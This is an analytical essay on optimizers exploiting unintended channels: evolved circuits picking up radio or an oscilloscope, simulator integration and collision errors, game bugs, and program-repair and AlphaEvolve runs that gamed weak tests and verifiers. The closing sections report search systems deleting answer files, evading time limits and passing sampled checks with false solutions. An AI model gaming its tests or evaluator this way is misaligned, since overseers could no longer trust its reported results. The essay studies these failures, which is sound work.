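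The circuit was sensitive to temperature, as expected of one that relies on the physical properties of its parts to keep time. During evolution, the chip's case had stayed within about 5°C of 31.2°C. At 31.2°C, the finished circuit gave a steady 0 volts below 1.6 kHz and a steady 5 volts above 4.5 kHz. Between those frequencies, the output switched rapidly between the two levels.

Thompson heated the chip to 43.0°C with a 60-watt light bulb and cooled it to 23.5°C by opening the laboratory windows on a breezy evening. When the chip was hot, the output for the 10 kHz tone dipped to 0 volts for a small part of the time. When it was cold, the output for the 1 kHz tone pulsed up to 5 volts for a small part of the time. The upper end of the switching range must therefore have moved from 4.5 kHz to above 10 kHz with only 12°C of warming. The circuit still worked perfectly over the 10-degree range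 in which it had evolved, and deteriorated gradually outside it.

Thompson tested whether the circuit depended on its location on the chip, since delays and capacitances vary slightly across the silicon. He loaded the final population into a completely different 10 × 10 region of the same chip. The circuit that had been the best lost about 7% of its score, but another member of the population came within 0.1% of perfect without further evolution, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance. When he moved the new population back to the original region, its best circuit also lost some of its score, but another member worked perfectly.

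So the circuit depended only slightly on its exact location. Most of what it exploited must have been present in both regions, perhaps because it came from the chip's design rather than from accidents of manufacture. The small remainder was specific to one region, and the slight variations within the population were enough to compensate for its loss.

Moving the circuit within a chip is an easier test than moving it between chips, however, because two regions of one chip come from the same manufacturing batch and share a power supply and, roughly, a temperature. When Thompson and Layzell later loaded the circuit onto another XC6216, it also performed worse. Thompson had expected differences between chips to cause trouble and proposed evolving circuits on about ten chips at once.

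### The experiment on newer chips

*Evolution in Materio*, a report on using the physics of materials for computation, describes a later search for a tone discriminator in a material instead of an FPGA, with tones of 100 Hz and 5 kHz. Each candidate's score was the percentage of samples in which the output was on the correct side of 0.1 volts. Some attempts failed, but at least one produced a working discriminator.

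This line of research nearly stopped on FPGAs. Xilinx discontinued the XC6200 series, for which it had, unusually, published the meaning of every configuration bit. Manufacturers of later chips kept this information secret and often encrypted the configuration data. In *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware* (2021), Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter blame the loss of the XC6200, though they acknowledge that others have pointed to slow tests and the difficulty of evolving larger circuits. They also note that most researchers prefer to evolve circuits in simulation, because manufacturers need designs that work on any copy of a device.

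Work could resume after programmers reverse-engineered the format of a cheap modern FPGA, the Lattice iCE40. Whitley and colleagues first tested how much copies of this chip differ. They loaded the same hand-designed oscillator onto four chips at room temperature, and it ran at frequencies from 9.365 to 9.912 MHz, a spread of about 6%.

They then evolved their own oscillator from 96 logic blocks without a clock. They scored each circuit by how close its number of pulses in one second came to a target, and the best circuit hit the target after about 75 generations. Its output stayed high and dipped at irregular intervals. Evenly and unevenly spaced pulses can give the same count, so by the earlier test the irregularity comes from a fault in the objective, and a perfect model of the chip would not have prevented it.

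The circuit's dependence on its chip and surroundings was a leak, and a much worse one than in Thompson's move across the XC6216. On two other iCE40 chips the evolved oscillator produced no measurable output, and on a third it ran at a completely different frequency, about 30 kHz. When Whitley and colleagues heated the original chip to 62°C, the frequency rose by several orders of magnitude before the output fell to zero. At 7°C the circuit produced no output until the chip had warmed up, which took several minutes. It recovered from both treatments. The comparison with Thompson is loose, because he moved a whole population to a different region of the same chip, whereas Whitley and colleagues moved only their best circuit, to different chips. Thompson's best circuit would also have looked less adaptable on its own.

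In *Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA*, Fritzsch, Hoffmann and Bogdan (2022) mapped the structure of Thompson's chip onto an iCE40 and evolved a working tone discriminator there. Thompson's result therefore did not depend on a quirk of one discontinued product, although the new circuit may well keep time differently.

Their system could also load over 130 times as many new circuits per second as earlier approaches. Loading time matters because one such experiment can need 250,000 configurations. In *Reduction of Bitstream Size for Low-Cost iCE40 FPGAs* (2022), the same three researchers cut the configuration file of an evolved circuit by up to 80% and estimated that their method saves more than 11 hours over a run of that length.

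## Circuits that used signals from the room

The grey cells in Thompson's circuit affected their neighbours inside a single chip. Layzell evolved his own circuits, and in several of them the unmodelled channel led outside the circuit to a measuring instrument, the mains supply or a nearby computer. Engineers leave such things out of circuit diagrams because they try to design circuits that work the same way whatever is nearby.

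### The evolvable motherboard

Thompson's circuit was hard to explain partly because nobody can put a probe inside an FPGA. Layzell therefore built a test bed, described in *The 'Evolvable Motherboard'* (Layzell, 1998), on which he could measure the voltage at almost any point. It is a triangular grid of wires joined by about 1,500 electronic switches, with sockets for up to six plug-in boards that hold components such as transistors. In the simplest encoding, each bit of a candidate's string opens or closes one switch, so the search determines how the components are connected.

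As with Thompson's chip, the search could safely try any string. Any short circuit across the supply passes through at least two switches, each with a resistance of more than 50 ohms, so a 2.5-volt supply cannot drive more than 25 milliamps through them, which is the most a switch can handle.

A circuit diagram shows a closed switch as a simple connection, but on the board it is a semiconductor device that acts as a small resistor, with a little capacitance and inductance. In an early run, Layzell gave the search a poor hand-designed NOT gate, a circuit that should output a high voltage for a low input and a low voltage for a high one. The search tripled the gate's score, mainly by connecting several switches in parallel to ground, which lowered their combined resistance.

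### An oscilloscope as a component

Layzell then evolved a NOT gate from random strings, using two transistors. A computer applied 50 high and 50 low inputs to each candidate in random order. The score rose with the gap between the output voltages for the two kinds of input, up to a maximum of 140,000. No circuit did anything useful for about 2,000 generations, but about 50 generations later the best one scored around 133,000.

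This circuit did not use the board's 0-volt line, so by its diagram it should not have worked. Layzell found that its current reached 0 volts through the 10-million-ohm input resistance of the oscilloscope he was using to watch the output. When he unplugged the oscilloscope, the circuit stopped working. He later simulated the circuit with a plain resistor in place of the oscilloscope, and the simulated version worked, which shows that the circuit needed only the oscilloscope's resistance. Layzell also replaced the transistors with others and got almost the same score, which rules out a dependence on quirks of the originals.

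The oscilloscope must have been connected while the search ran, so its resistance affected the scores just as a component's would. Layzell treated the oscilloscope only as a way to observe the circuit, and a separate converter card did the scoring. The leak was not inevitable, because another NOT gate, which Layzell evolved with a different encoding and ten transistors available, worked without the oscilloscope.

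### The oscillator task

Layzell's next task was an oscillator, a circuit whose output rises and falls at a regular rate. Designers usually set the rate with a capacitor that discharges through a resistor, and slower oscillators need larger component values. Large capacitors are hard to build into a chip, so Layzell wanted to do without them. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes the experiment, which used ten transistors and no capacitors and had a target frequency of 25 kHz.

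Loops of logic gates oscillate readily, but a network of transistors does so only at precise voltages and currents, which a random circuit hardly ever has. Preliminary runs that rewarded only the frequency and amplitude of an oscillation confirmed this. Layzell therefore rewarded the amplitude of any output, even noise, to give selection something to start from. The score was

F = a, if f ≤ 60 Hz

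F = a + k · (f_min / f_max) · (f_target − |f_target − f|), if f > 60 Hz

Here a is the average amplitude and f the average frequency over 20 samples taken 100 microseconds apart. The ratio of the lowest to the highest sampled frequency, f_min / f_max, rewards a steady signal, and the last bracket is largest when f is exactly 25 kHz. An electronic converter measured the frequency as a voltage, with 3 volts representing 25 kHz, and responded only to signals stronger than 10 millivolts. The constant k is the converter's ratio of volts to frequency, so a perfectly steady 25 kHz signal scored 3 on the second term.

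Layzell had anticipated one signal from the room, the 50 Hz hum that can leak into a circuit from British mains electricity. He set the 60 Hz limit so that a circuit could not earn the frequency reward by picking up this hum.

Ten of the 20 runs produced an oscillator within 1% of the target frequency and with an amplitude of at least 100 millivolts. These were the first oscillators evolved on real hardware to reach their target frequency. Bird and Layzell could not explain exactly how the circuits worked. Replacing the transistors with nominally identical ones changed the frequency by as much as 30%, so these circuits, unlike the NOT gate, depended on their particular parts. A simulation that included all the stray capacitance they expected in the circuit failed to oscillate. They suspected that the switches were important but could probe only the switches' terminals, not the circuitry inside.

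The two simulations had different results because Layzell already knew what was missing from the model of the NOT gate and could represent it with a single resistor, but had to guess what to add for the oscillators.

### The evolved radio

Some other circuits scored well without oscillating stably. On the oscilloscope, their outputs were only 10 to 50 millivolts, too weak to count among the ten successes, and the frequency fluctuated rapidly. Bird and Layzell concluded that these circuits were amplifying radio signals from PCs in the laboratory.

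The score made this possible in two ways. The amplitude term rewarded amplifiers regardless of what they amplified, and the sampling window was so short (2 milliseconds, or only 50 cycles at 25 kHz) that an unsteady signal could look steady. These effects probably worked in sequence. An amplifier would score a little for amplitude until its output passed the converter's 10-millivolt threshold, after which it could also score for frequency. If both terms are in volts, a 30-millivolt signal would score only 0.03 for amplitude but up to 3 for frequency.

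To receive radio waves, a circuit needs an aerial and a very high input impedance (resistance to incoming current), because a makeshift aerial supplies hardly any current. The circuits used the copper tracks of the printed circuit board as the aerial, joined to an open switch with an impedance of at least 100 million ohms. A billionth of an amp through that impedance produces at least a tenth of a volt. The circuit diagram shows neither the aerial nor the impedance, because it treats a track as a plain wire and an open switch as a break in the circuit.

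Bird and Layzell confirmed the high impedance using many of the circuits that did not oscillate. When someone brought a hand close to one of these circuits, its output voltage rose and stayed high, and it fell if the person was connected to earth. There is less evidence that the signals came from the PCs. Bird and Layzell write that it "seems" some circuits had amplified signals from the PCs, but their paper does not describe a test with the PCs switched off.

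Salon's *When machines breed* (2004) describes one circuit that "cheated" by becoming a radio, though Bird and Layzell describe several. In a perfectly shielded laboratory, the same circuits would have had only noise to amplify and would probably have scored little beyond the amplitude reward. The main cause was therefore a leak, although a score that distinguished making a signal from passing one on would have removed the advantage of passing one on.

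### A soldering iron and the order of the switches

Some of the successful oscillators also depended on their surroundings. They stopped working when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench. The laboratory had good power supplies and extensive filtering, but the circuits apparently responded to tiny disturbances in their supply voltage.

Layzell tested whether the circuits needed the iron to be on by loading one onto the board again. It oscillated whether the iron was on or off, but failed if he set the same switches in a different order. Bird and Layzell suggest that oscillation depended on some initial condition, such as a stored charge, that arose only when he set the switches in the original order.

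Both observations fit a circuit that can either oscillate or stay quiet, depending on how it starts. The disturbance from the iron would have stopped the oscillation, and reloading would have restarted it. The board sets its switches one at a time, so it briefly forms a series of other circuits before each candidate is complete, and these can leave charge behind. The circuit diagram shows only the final connections, so judging by the diagram alone, the order of switching should not matter.

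Jason Lohn, who led a group at NASA's Ames Research Center that evolved circuits and antennas, told Salon about a similar problem. Researchers had sometimes mistakenly powered a circuit through a faulty wire, and repairing the wire often ruined many of the most promising circuits.

Bird and Layzell compare such circuits to organisms that live in nearly constant conditions and tend to be specialised for them. They accept that restricting the search would make the circuits easier to understand, but argue that it would also remove the chance of finding something like the radio, which they regard as a discovery as well as a failure.

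### Pask's electrochemical ear

Bird and Layzell knew of only one earlier device that had made its own sensor in a comparable way. Gordon Pask, a British researcher in cybernetics (the study of control and feedback in machines and living things), demonstrated it in 1958. Bird and Di Paolo write in *Gordon Pask and His Maverick Machines* that he is perhaps best remembered for automated teaching.

Pask placed small platinum electrodes in a dish of ferrous sulphate solution and passed an electric current through it. Iron threads grew between the electrodes where the most current flowed. Because a thread conducts better than the solution, it drew more current and kept growing, while threads that carried none dissolved back into the acidic solution. The total current was limited, so the growth of one thread left less for the others.

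Pask connected some of the electrodes to output devices, which let him judge how the whole assembly behaved. He rewarded behaviour he wanted by raising the current, which allowed more growth but did not specify its form. Vibration, temperature, magnetic fields and the chemistry of the solution all affected the threads, so any of these could become an input if responding to it brought more current. Pask trained one assembly in about half a day to distinguish a 50 Hz tone from a 100 Hz one. He also grew one that detected magnetism and one that responded to differences in acidity. Bird and Layzell give no figures for how reliably these assemblies worked.

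Like the radio, the ear used parts that had no fixed function and responded to many physical influences. But Pask wanted a sensor and left the channels open on purpose, whereas Layzell got a receiver when he wanted an oscillator. Pask's material also changed its physical structure, while the radio used existing hardware in a new way.

*Towards Epistemically Autonomous Robots* (Bird, Layzell and colleagues, 2003) retells both cases for artists who want machines with unforeseen behaviour. An editing error in the printed article credited the researchers with arranging the radio's aerial. The journal published a correction because the example was meant to show that the circuits had arranged it.

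### Inputs that a simulation excludes

Bird and Layzell draw a conclusion about simulation from these two devices. They call a sensor novel if it responds to something in the environment that the organism or device did not use before. Their biological example is a bone that was part of the gill apparatus in fish, later supported the jaw, and eventually became one of the small bones that carry sound through the mammalian ear.

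They argue that a programmer simulating a sensor must write down how each stimulus changes the sensor's state, and can include only the parts of the environment that seem relevant, because a program that included everything would be too slow to run. A search inside the simulation can combine these interactions in new ways but cannot add to them, so it cannot produce a novel sensor, which needs an interaction the programmer left out. An ordinary circuit simulator would not have included the PCs near Layzell's oscillators or the copper tracks that picked up the PCs' signals.

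Bird and colleagues explain the difference by analogy with language. A simulated search can form new words from a fixed alphabet, while the radio and the ear added new letters to it.

If a programmer included radio waves in the simulation, a simulated circuit that began to use them would arguably have a sensor that was new to it. Bird and Layzell answer that choosing from a list somebody else wrote is not the same as constructing a sensor, so their conclusion is partly a matter of definition. They also vary in how strongly they state it, sometimes calling such a simulation practically impossible and sometimes claiming that only physical systems could ever do it. The 2003 article is more cautious and leaves open whether pure computation can generate new basic elements. It is easier to defend the narrower claim that a simulated search cannot discover a signal in the laboratory that the programmer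 left out of the simulation.

David Dalrymple's post *Side-channels* gives the general reason. If a machine correctly computes a deterministic function, the result can depend only on the function's inputs, and not on anything else about the machine or its surroundings. A simulated oscillator therefore cannot use signals from a nearby PC, even if the wiring of the computer running the simulation would make a good aerial.

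Commenters on the post object that real hardware computes correctly only approximately. Cosmic rays flip bits in memory, and heat and processor faults cause other errors. Dalrymple accepts that error correction makes such mistakes rarer without eliminating them. This matters little for most simulated searches, because an occasional random error only adds noise to the score. It matters more if some candidates can reliably cause or detect such errors and benefit from doing so.

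A program can also compute correctly without doing what its author intended. Another reply is that a long sum of rounded numbers can come out slightly differently depending on how the program divides it among processors. Fixing the division makes the result deterministic but does not remove the rounding errors. Bird and Layzell's premise that the experimenter fixes every interaction in advance is therefore too strong. The experimenter fixes the code, and the code can allow interactions that nobody intended, such as the integration errors that gave some of Sims's swimming creatures their speed.

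## Errors in simulated physics and game programs

Someone who builds a simulator has some physics in mind, writes equations for it, and then writes a program that solves the equations approximately. Leaks can occur at either step, because the equations may omit part of the physics or the program may not follow the equations. Game designers similarly imagine a game, set out its rules, and write a program that may not enforce them.

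The earlier formula s = m + e can therefore be split further. If m is the score that a candidate would get under the intended physics, then

s = m + e₁ + e₂

where e₁ is the error in the equations and e₂ is the error in the program. When e₂ comes from coarse time steps, an experimenter can estimate it by running the same candidate again with much shorter ones. If its advantage disappears, the program was responsible. Estimating e₁ takes something from outside the simulator, such as a real robot or a better theory.

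### Energy from the time step

The simplest way to advance a simulation is Euler's method, which assumes that velocity and acceleration stay constant during each step. A frictionless oscillator, such as a weight on a spring, shows what goes wrong. Let x be its position and v its velocity, in units that make its (angular) frequency 1. The exact equations are x′ = v and v′ = −x, and the energy (x² + v²)/2 never changes. With a time step h, Euler's method computes

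x_new = x + hv

v_new = v − hx

When we square both lines and add them, the terms in xv cancel:

x_new² + v_new² = (1 + h²)(x² + v²)

So every step multiplies the energy by 1 + h². For h = 0.1, the energy grows by only 1% per step, but after 1,000 steps, or about 16 swings, it has grown by a factor of about 21,000. With steps a tenth as long, it grows by a factor of only 2.7 over the same 16 swings.

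Faster oscillators gain far more energy. At frequency ω and time step h, energy is multiplied by 1 + (ωh)² at each step. With h = 0.1, the energy of an oscillator at ω = 0.1 grows by about 10% in 1,000 steps, while at ω = 2 it grows by a factor of about 10¹⁷. A programmer who checks the simulator only on slow movements will see nothing wrong.

A swimming creature also loses energy to drag. If drag adds a term −cv to the acceleration, the average factor per step becomes 1 − hc + (ωh)², provided the drag is weak enough for the part to keep oscillating. The motion then grows whenever hω² is greater than c. Muscles would have to replace all the energy lost to drag under exact mechanics, but under Euler's method a body part that shakes fast enough gains more energy from numerical error than it loses to drag, and the creature can use the surplus to push itself along. If the score is swimming speed,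 each mutation that makes the part shake slightly faster can raise the score slightly, so the behaviour can evolve gradually.

Lehman and colleagues report that Sims's simulator at first used Euler's method, which worked well for typical motion. Some of his swimmers then exploited the method's integration errors, reaching unrealistic speeds by quickly twitching small body parts. Small parts probably suited this because muscle strength in his simulator grew with cross-section and mass with volume, so halving a creature's dimensions doubled its strength per unit of mass. The simulator Sims eventually published used a more accurate method, which estimated its own error and adjusted the step size.

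His jumping creatures exploited a different fault. If a creature knocked the corners of two of its own parts together in a certain way, an error in the collision code threw it into the air. This was also a leak between the equations and the program, though shorter time steps might not have fixed it.

*Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies and Controllers* describes how Taylor and Massey rebuilt Sims's system on a commercial physics engine in 1999 and early 2000, usually with a time step of 0.05 seconds. Some creatures moved so violently that numerical errors accumulated until their body parts flew apart. The scores rewarded movement, so an exploding creature could have scored very well. The program therefore counted the engine's warnings, checked for very high velocities, and stopped the trial of any creature that failed these checks. Taylor and Massey thought that evolution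 would almost inevitably run into such weaknesses in any physics engine.

### Objects in the same place

Simulated solid objects often overlap briefly, which real ones cannot do. An object falling at speed v moves a distance vh in a time step of length h, so it can end the step up to vh below the floor. The engine then pushes it out. If the push works like a spring of stiffness k, the object gains up to ½k(vh)² of energy that it did not lose on the way in, an amount that quadruples when the step length doubles.

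Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots made of small cells in a simulator that set its time step automatically. To save computation, it used longer steps for robots with fewer cells, which it estimated to be more stable. According to Lehman and colleagues, evolution produced robots with only a few cells. During the long steps, their lowest cells sank into the ground undetected, and the correcting force made the robots vibrate and drift quickly.

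In the designers' intended mechanics, a creature's size does not affect how accurately the laws of motion hold, so this was another leak. Body size affected the time step through an unmodelled channel, which let a creature change the physics that applied to it. The team raised the minimum size, increased damping on ground contact, and adjusted the time-step calculation.

Modern physics engines still make errors when simulating contact. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examines benchmarks that score robot-control programs on simulated tasks. In one episode, a robot placed a can in a basket and let go. In one 4-millisecond step, the can's speed rose from 0.2 to 22 metres per second, although no part of the robot was touching it. The can flew out of the basket, and the benchmark recorded a failure.

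They traced these ejections to a fixed threshold in PhysX, the physics engine behind several of the benchmarks. When PhysX calculates the distance between two objects, it treats very small triangles as having no area. In the version they studied, the threshold was about 1.7 square centimetres, which is large compared with the pieces of a thin basket wall. PhysX then calculated that the can and the wall overlapped by about 2 centimetres when they were not touching, and it removed the false overlap in one step. Moving an object 21.5 millimetres (the median overlap) in 4 milliseconds requires a speed of 5.4 metres per second.

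With a much smaller threshold, one of the control programs succeeded in 98 of 100 new episodes, up from 89, and no object was thrown. The fault also depends on how an engine handles overlap. When Zhou and colleagues set the can down in 300 positions inside the basket, PhysX threw it in 91% of them, while MuJoCo, which separates overlapping objects over several steps, threw it in 5%.

This leak mostly lowered scores, and nothing in the paper suggests that a control program learned to use it. That fits the earlier condition that selection favours an unmodelled effect only if it raises the score. But the same effect could easily raise a different score. If the task were to throw the can as far as possible, a search could use the basket wall to launch it.

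### Carbon atoms on one point

William Punch and a group of physicists seem to have met a leak in the equations themselves, whereas in Sims's and Cheney's cases the equations were sound and the program departed from them. They used an evolutionary search to look for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, hoping for something like a buckyball, a hollow cage of carbon. The score came from a well-tested model of the forces between the atoms. As Lehman and colleagues tell it, the search placed all the atoms on the same point. The physicists asked, "Why did your genetic algorithm violate the laws of physics?" Punch's team asked why the physics model allowed this. The physicists patched the model, but ended the collaboration after the next run broke another physical law.

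Lehman and colleagues do not say which formula the physicists used, but a standard one shows how this can happen. The Buckingham potential gives the energy of two atoms at distance r as

E(r) = A·exp(−Br) − C/r⁶

with positive constants A, B and C. At ordinary distances the first term keeps the atoms apart. As r approaches zero, however, the first term never exceeds A while the second falls without limit, so two atoms on the same point have the lowest energy of all. Scientists who study atoms at realistic distances need never notice.

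Lehman and colleagues list the case under misspecified fitness. That is defensible if the designers' model was the formula itself, because the formula did give the pile of atoms a very low energy. But the physicists were interested in real carbon, whose atoms repel each other strongly at short range, so a real pile would have had a very high energy. The classification is uncertain, but the case looks more like a leak between the physics and the equations, especially as the physicists repaired the formula and kept searching for low energy.

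The same group of anecdotes includes an optical system that performed twice as well as earlier designs but contained a lens more than 20 metres thick. The design would have scored just as well in an exact optical simulation, so the problem was that the objective did not account for thickness.

### Simulators that learn from recordings

Some simulators use a neural network instead of written equations of motion. The network learns from recordings to predict what will happen next, and a search then trains a controller on its predictions. Errors in such a simulator come largely from what is missing from the recordings.

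*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a sequel to the collection by Lehman and colleagues, describes an early example. In 2018 David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained a network to imitate the video game Doom, and then trained a controller to survive inside the imitation. The controller found a way of moving that stopped the monsters from firing in some games and made fireballs vanish as they formed. Moving this way has no such effect in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber explained that the controller visits situations far from the training data, where the network's predictions are wrong.

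*Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) reports a similar failure with ANYmal D, a four-legged robot. The learned simulators predicted unseen recordings accurately, but their 10,000 rows of training data contained no falls. When a search trained walking controllers in one type of these simulators, at most about one of 512 simulated episodes (0.2%) ended in a fall. Outside the learned simulators, the same controllers fell in all 80 episodes.

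The failed controllers had moved into conditions 6.6 to 7.9 times further from the training data than those of a working controller. The simulators also missed most falls when given the true history, predicting a real fall within 0.2 seconds in at most 12% of cases. To succeed in simulation, the search only had to move away from the recorded conditions, where the simulator kept the robot upright.

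Training on a real robot removes errors of this kind. *The Open Ant* (2026), which describes a robot for reinforcement learning research, reports that controllers in early trials exploited inaccuracies in the simulator, and argues that learning on the hardware avoids this problem because the true dynamics apply. But an optimizer can still exploit physical effects that the designers did not consider, as happened with Layzell's radio, which evolved on real hardware. The Open Ant also gradually wore holes in its feet as it learned, an effect that a simulation would probably have left out.

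### Legal strategies and program faults

A surprising strategy in a game is not a leak if the rules allow it. Dharna and colleagues retell an example from CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which a reinforcement learning agent circled in a lagoon and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It never finished the race, but it scored 20% more on average than human players. The game worked as its designers intended. The fault was in the objective, because the experimenters used the game's points as the score when they wanted the agent to win races.

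One set of experiments with the strategy game StarCraft II showed both a bad objective and an abstraction leak. Agents rewarded for damaging the enemy learned to let enemy shields recharge and then damage them again. Recharging shields are part of the game, so the problem was the objective. In other runs, the agents learned to leave the area in which the experimenters' software controlled them. The game's built-in player then took over and fought quite well. This was a leak because the experimenters assumed that the agents' decisions produced the victories, and leaving the area would have gained nothing if that had been true.

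The Atari game Q\*bert shows how much the verdict can depend on a detail. In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) used a simple evolution strategy to train networks to play it. In each round, their program made 798 copies of a network, added random noise to the 1.7 million numbers that defined each copy, and played a game with each one. It then moved the network towards a weighted average of the best 50.

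One network completed the first level and then jumped from platform to platform, apparently at random. The game should have moved on to the second level, but the platforms blinked and the score rose to nearly a million within the time limit. According to Lehman and colleagues, the previous record was about 24,000. This strategy exists only in the program, so it is a leak, although Chrabaszcz and colleagues did not know what caused it.

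The bug was hard to reach. The same network scored low in 22 of 30 test games, which differed in the random idle moves at the start. The three full-length training runs had average scores of 263,242, 16,673 and 5,137, and only the first is high enough to include games near a million. About a fifth of the way through training, the best average was 8,000. These results are consistent with the earlier calculation for rare leaks.

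Another Q\*bert network repeatedly jumped off the platform when an enemy was beside it. The enemy followed and died, and the network collected points for the kill. Chrabaszcz and colleagues write that the player loses a life each time but earns enough points to gain a new one. If so, the strategy obeys the rules, and the objective was at fault if the experimenters wanted the network to finish levels. Lehman and colleagues write that, because of a bug, the game does not count the jump as a lost life, which would make the behaviour a leak. The disagreement is puzzling because Chrabaszcz and Hutter co-wrote both papers.

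### Opponents and physics inside a game

In 1997 students in a class at the University of Texas at Austin wrote programs to play five-in-a-row on an infinite board. One entry used an evolved neural network whose output encoding let it select squares extremely far away. It evolved to play such a square early, which won many games. The opposing programs enlarged their stored boards to include the distant square, ran out of memory and crashed, which counted as a forfeit. A board a million squares on each side has a trillion cells, far more than a student's computer could hold in 1997.

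The rules of five-in-a-row allow a distant move, but it should be a wasted turn. It won only because the opponents' programs could not represent the board that the rules describe. This was a leak under the rules of the game, but a legal win under the rules of the tournament, because a program that crashed lost the match. I think it is better to call it a leak, since the point of the exercise was to write a program that played well.

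Most of the surprises in OpenAI's version of hide-and-seek came from its physics, because the game's rules are simple. In 2019 Bowen Baker and colleagues trained two teams of agents to play the game in MuJoCo, with movable boxes, ramps and walls. Dharna and colleagues recount that the first playground had no edges, and the hiders picked up a wall and ran away behind it forever. The fault lay in the task's rules, not the simulator, since exact physics would also have allowed this on an endless plain. The experimenters enclosed the playground and added a penalty for leaving it.

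Later the seekers learned to climb onto a box and "surf" on it to the hiders' shelter. The agents moved by applying a force to themselves, even when they were not touching the ground. A real person standing on a box could not move it this way, because they would have nothing outside the box to push against. The engine applied the force as specified, and shorter time steps would not have stopped the surfing, so the leak was a mismatch between the intended physics and the simulation's equations.

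The hiders pushed ramps into a corner at an angle that made the ramps pass through the wall, so the seekers could not use them. This looks like a fault in the program, but the error may lie partly in MuJoCo's equations, which deliberately let objects overlap a little and separate gradually.

### Searching for bugs on purpose

Game companies now use optimizers to find such weaknesses before players do. In *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery* (2026), Fuchs, Gosselin-Grant and colleagues at Electronic Arts trained agents to score against the computer-controlled goalie in a development version of the ice hockey game NHL 26. Reinforcement learning tends to settle on one solution, so they extended it to look for several. A single experiment found six ways to beat the goalie, similar to those that human testers had found in sessions lasting hours. It is doubtful that these count as leaks, because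 the agents did score real goals, even though the designers wanted a goalie that was hard to fool.

*Leveraging LLM Agents for Automated Video Game Testing* (2025) describes TITAN, a system that uses language models to test games. TITAN found a place where a character could pass through walls and floors, and a quest that ended after five kills instead of the stated six. Both are clear leaks, and the second would help any optimizer rewarded for finishing quests quickly. TITAN also froze one game by pressing an on-screen button. An older reinforcement learning tester never found this bug because it always used the inventory menu for the same action.

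The claim that a search will almost inevitably find an engine's weaknesses needs qualifying. *GBQA* (2026) tested language models on 30 games with 124 human-verified bugs, and the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, found fewer than half. Newer models may do better. The test also differs from the cases above because the models had to recognise bugs, while Sims's swimmers only had to swim faster.

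## Verifiers, timers and test programs

When Thompson evolved his tone discriminator, each candidate circuit ran on one chip while a separate computer and an analogue integrator worked out its score. A circuit could exploit a quirk of the integrator, but it could not touch the computer's files. Candidate programs often can, because they usually run on the same machine as the evaluator and share its memory, clock and files. This lets them affect the judging, so the evaluator is part of the substrate. The designer imagines only a one-way process, in which the candidate turns an input into an output and the evaluator then judges the output.

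### GenProg and its tests

GenProg, a system from the late 2000s, repairs faulty programs by evolution. The user supplies the faulty program and a set of tests, including some that the program already passes and at least one that it fails because of the bug. *ARJA* (2017), a paper on a later repair system, says that GenProg edits a program by deleting a statement, replacing it with another, or inserting another before it. Versions that pass more tests are likely to have more offspring, and the search can stop when one version passes them all.

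Lehman and colleagues report that MIT Lincoln Laboratory tried GenProg on a faulty sorting program. The tests checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg made the program return an empty list, which passed because it contains nothing out of order. This was a bad objective, not a leak, because an empty list would have passed even if the program and its evaluator had been completely separate.

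In another project, the experimenters limited how much processor time each candidate program could use, to stop runaway calculations. GenProg produced programs that slept forever. Sleeping uses no processor time, so these programs never reached the limit. The experimenters had used processor time as a stand-in for elapsed time, which works only for programs that keep computing. Lehman and colleagues do not say whether sleeping raised a program's score or only kept the evaluator from stopping it.

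The candidate that deleted the files of correct answers caused the test function to give every candidate a perfect score, including programs that were still plainly broken. In the formula s = m + e, a score is a property of one candidate, but here one candidate changed the scores of the others through the disk they shared. Because all the scores were now equal, the deletion gave that candidate no advantage, and selection could no longer be based on differences in score.

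A program under repair can also help run the tests that evaluate it. In *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) describe an audit in which other researchers re-ran archived repairs from this period. Some of the test programs had checked only weak stand-ins for the correct output. One of the programs under repair was the interpreter for the programming language PHP, and the patched interpreter helped run its own tests, so a patch that damaged the interpreter could also damage the testing.

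GenProg's largest evaluation counted 55 of 105 bugs as fixed because GenProg had found versions that passed the tests. The later audit judged only 2 of the 105 to be correctly fixed. *Automatic Repair of Real Bugs* (2015) attributes the difference to an experimental error, which is a fault in the evaluator, and to bugs that the tests did not fully specify, which is a weakness in the objective. The totals do not show how much each contributed.

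A longer search does not necessarily help when the tests are weak. Wu and colleagues cite an analysis of two other repair systems, SPR and Prophet, in which incorrect patches that passed the tests outnumbered correct ones by orders of magnitude. Letting the systems consider more kinds of patch made them find fewer correct repairs in that analysis, because they tended to find an incorrect patch that passed the tests before they found a correct one.

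### Checks at sample points

Many evaluators check a condition at a limited number of points and treat the result as true everywhere. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, ran into this problem in mathematics. It keeps a population of programs, uses a language model to modify some of the better ones, runs the new programs and scores the results. In its usual mode, each program searches for the best mathematical object it can find in a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, and receives that object's score.

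Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. The system matched the best known results in most cases and improved on several. They also describe a "cheating phenomenon", in which the system exploited loopholes in how they had set up a problem. In one example, a "leaky verifier" tested a global condition, such as positivity, only in a discrete approximation. In another, the evaluator relied on answers from cheap, unreliable language models.

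Suppose that a function f must never be negative between 0 and 1, and that the evaluator checks it at the points x = k/n, where k runs from 0 to n. Now take

f(x) = −A·sin²(πnx)

with A greater than zero. At every checked point the sine is zero, so f is zero and passes. Everywhere else f is negative, and it falls to −A halfway between neighbouring points. Since sin² averages one half over whole cycles, the integral of f from 0 to 1 is −A/2. With n = 100 and A = 10, the function passes all 101 checks and has an integral of −5, although a function that is never negative cannot have an integral below zero.

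If the score rewards a small integral, the search can improve its score without limit by increasing A. Each small increase in A raises the score a little, so selection can reach this leak in small steps. Georgiev and colleagues found that in some cases a continuous score guided AlphaEvolve better than a discrete one, such as a count, but a continuous score can also guide a search towards a false solution.

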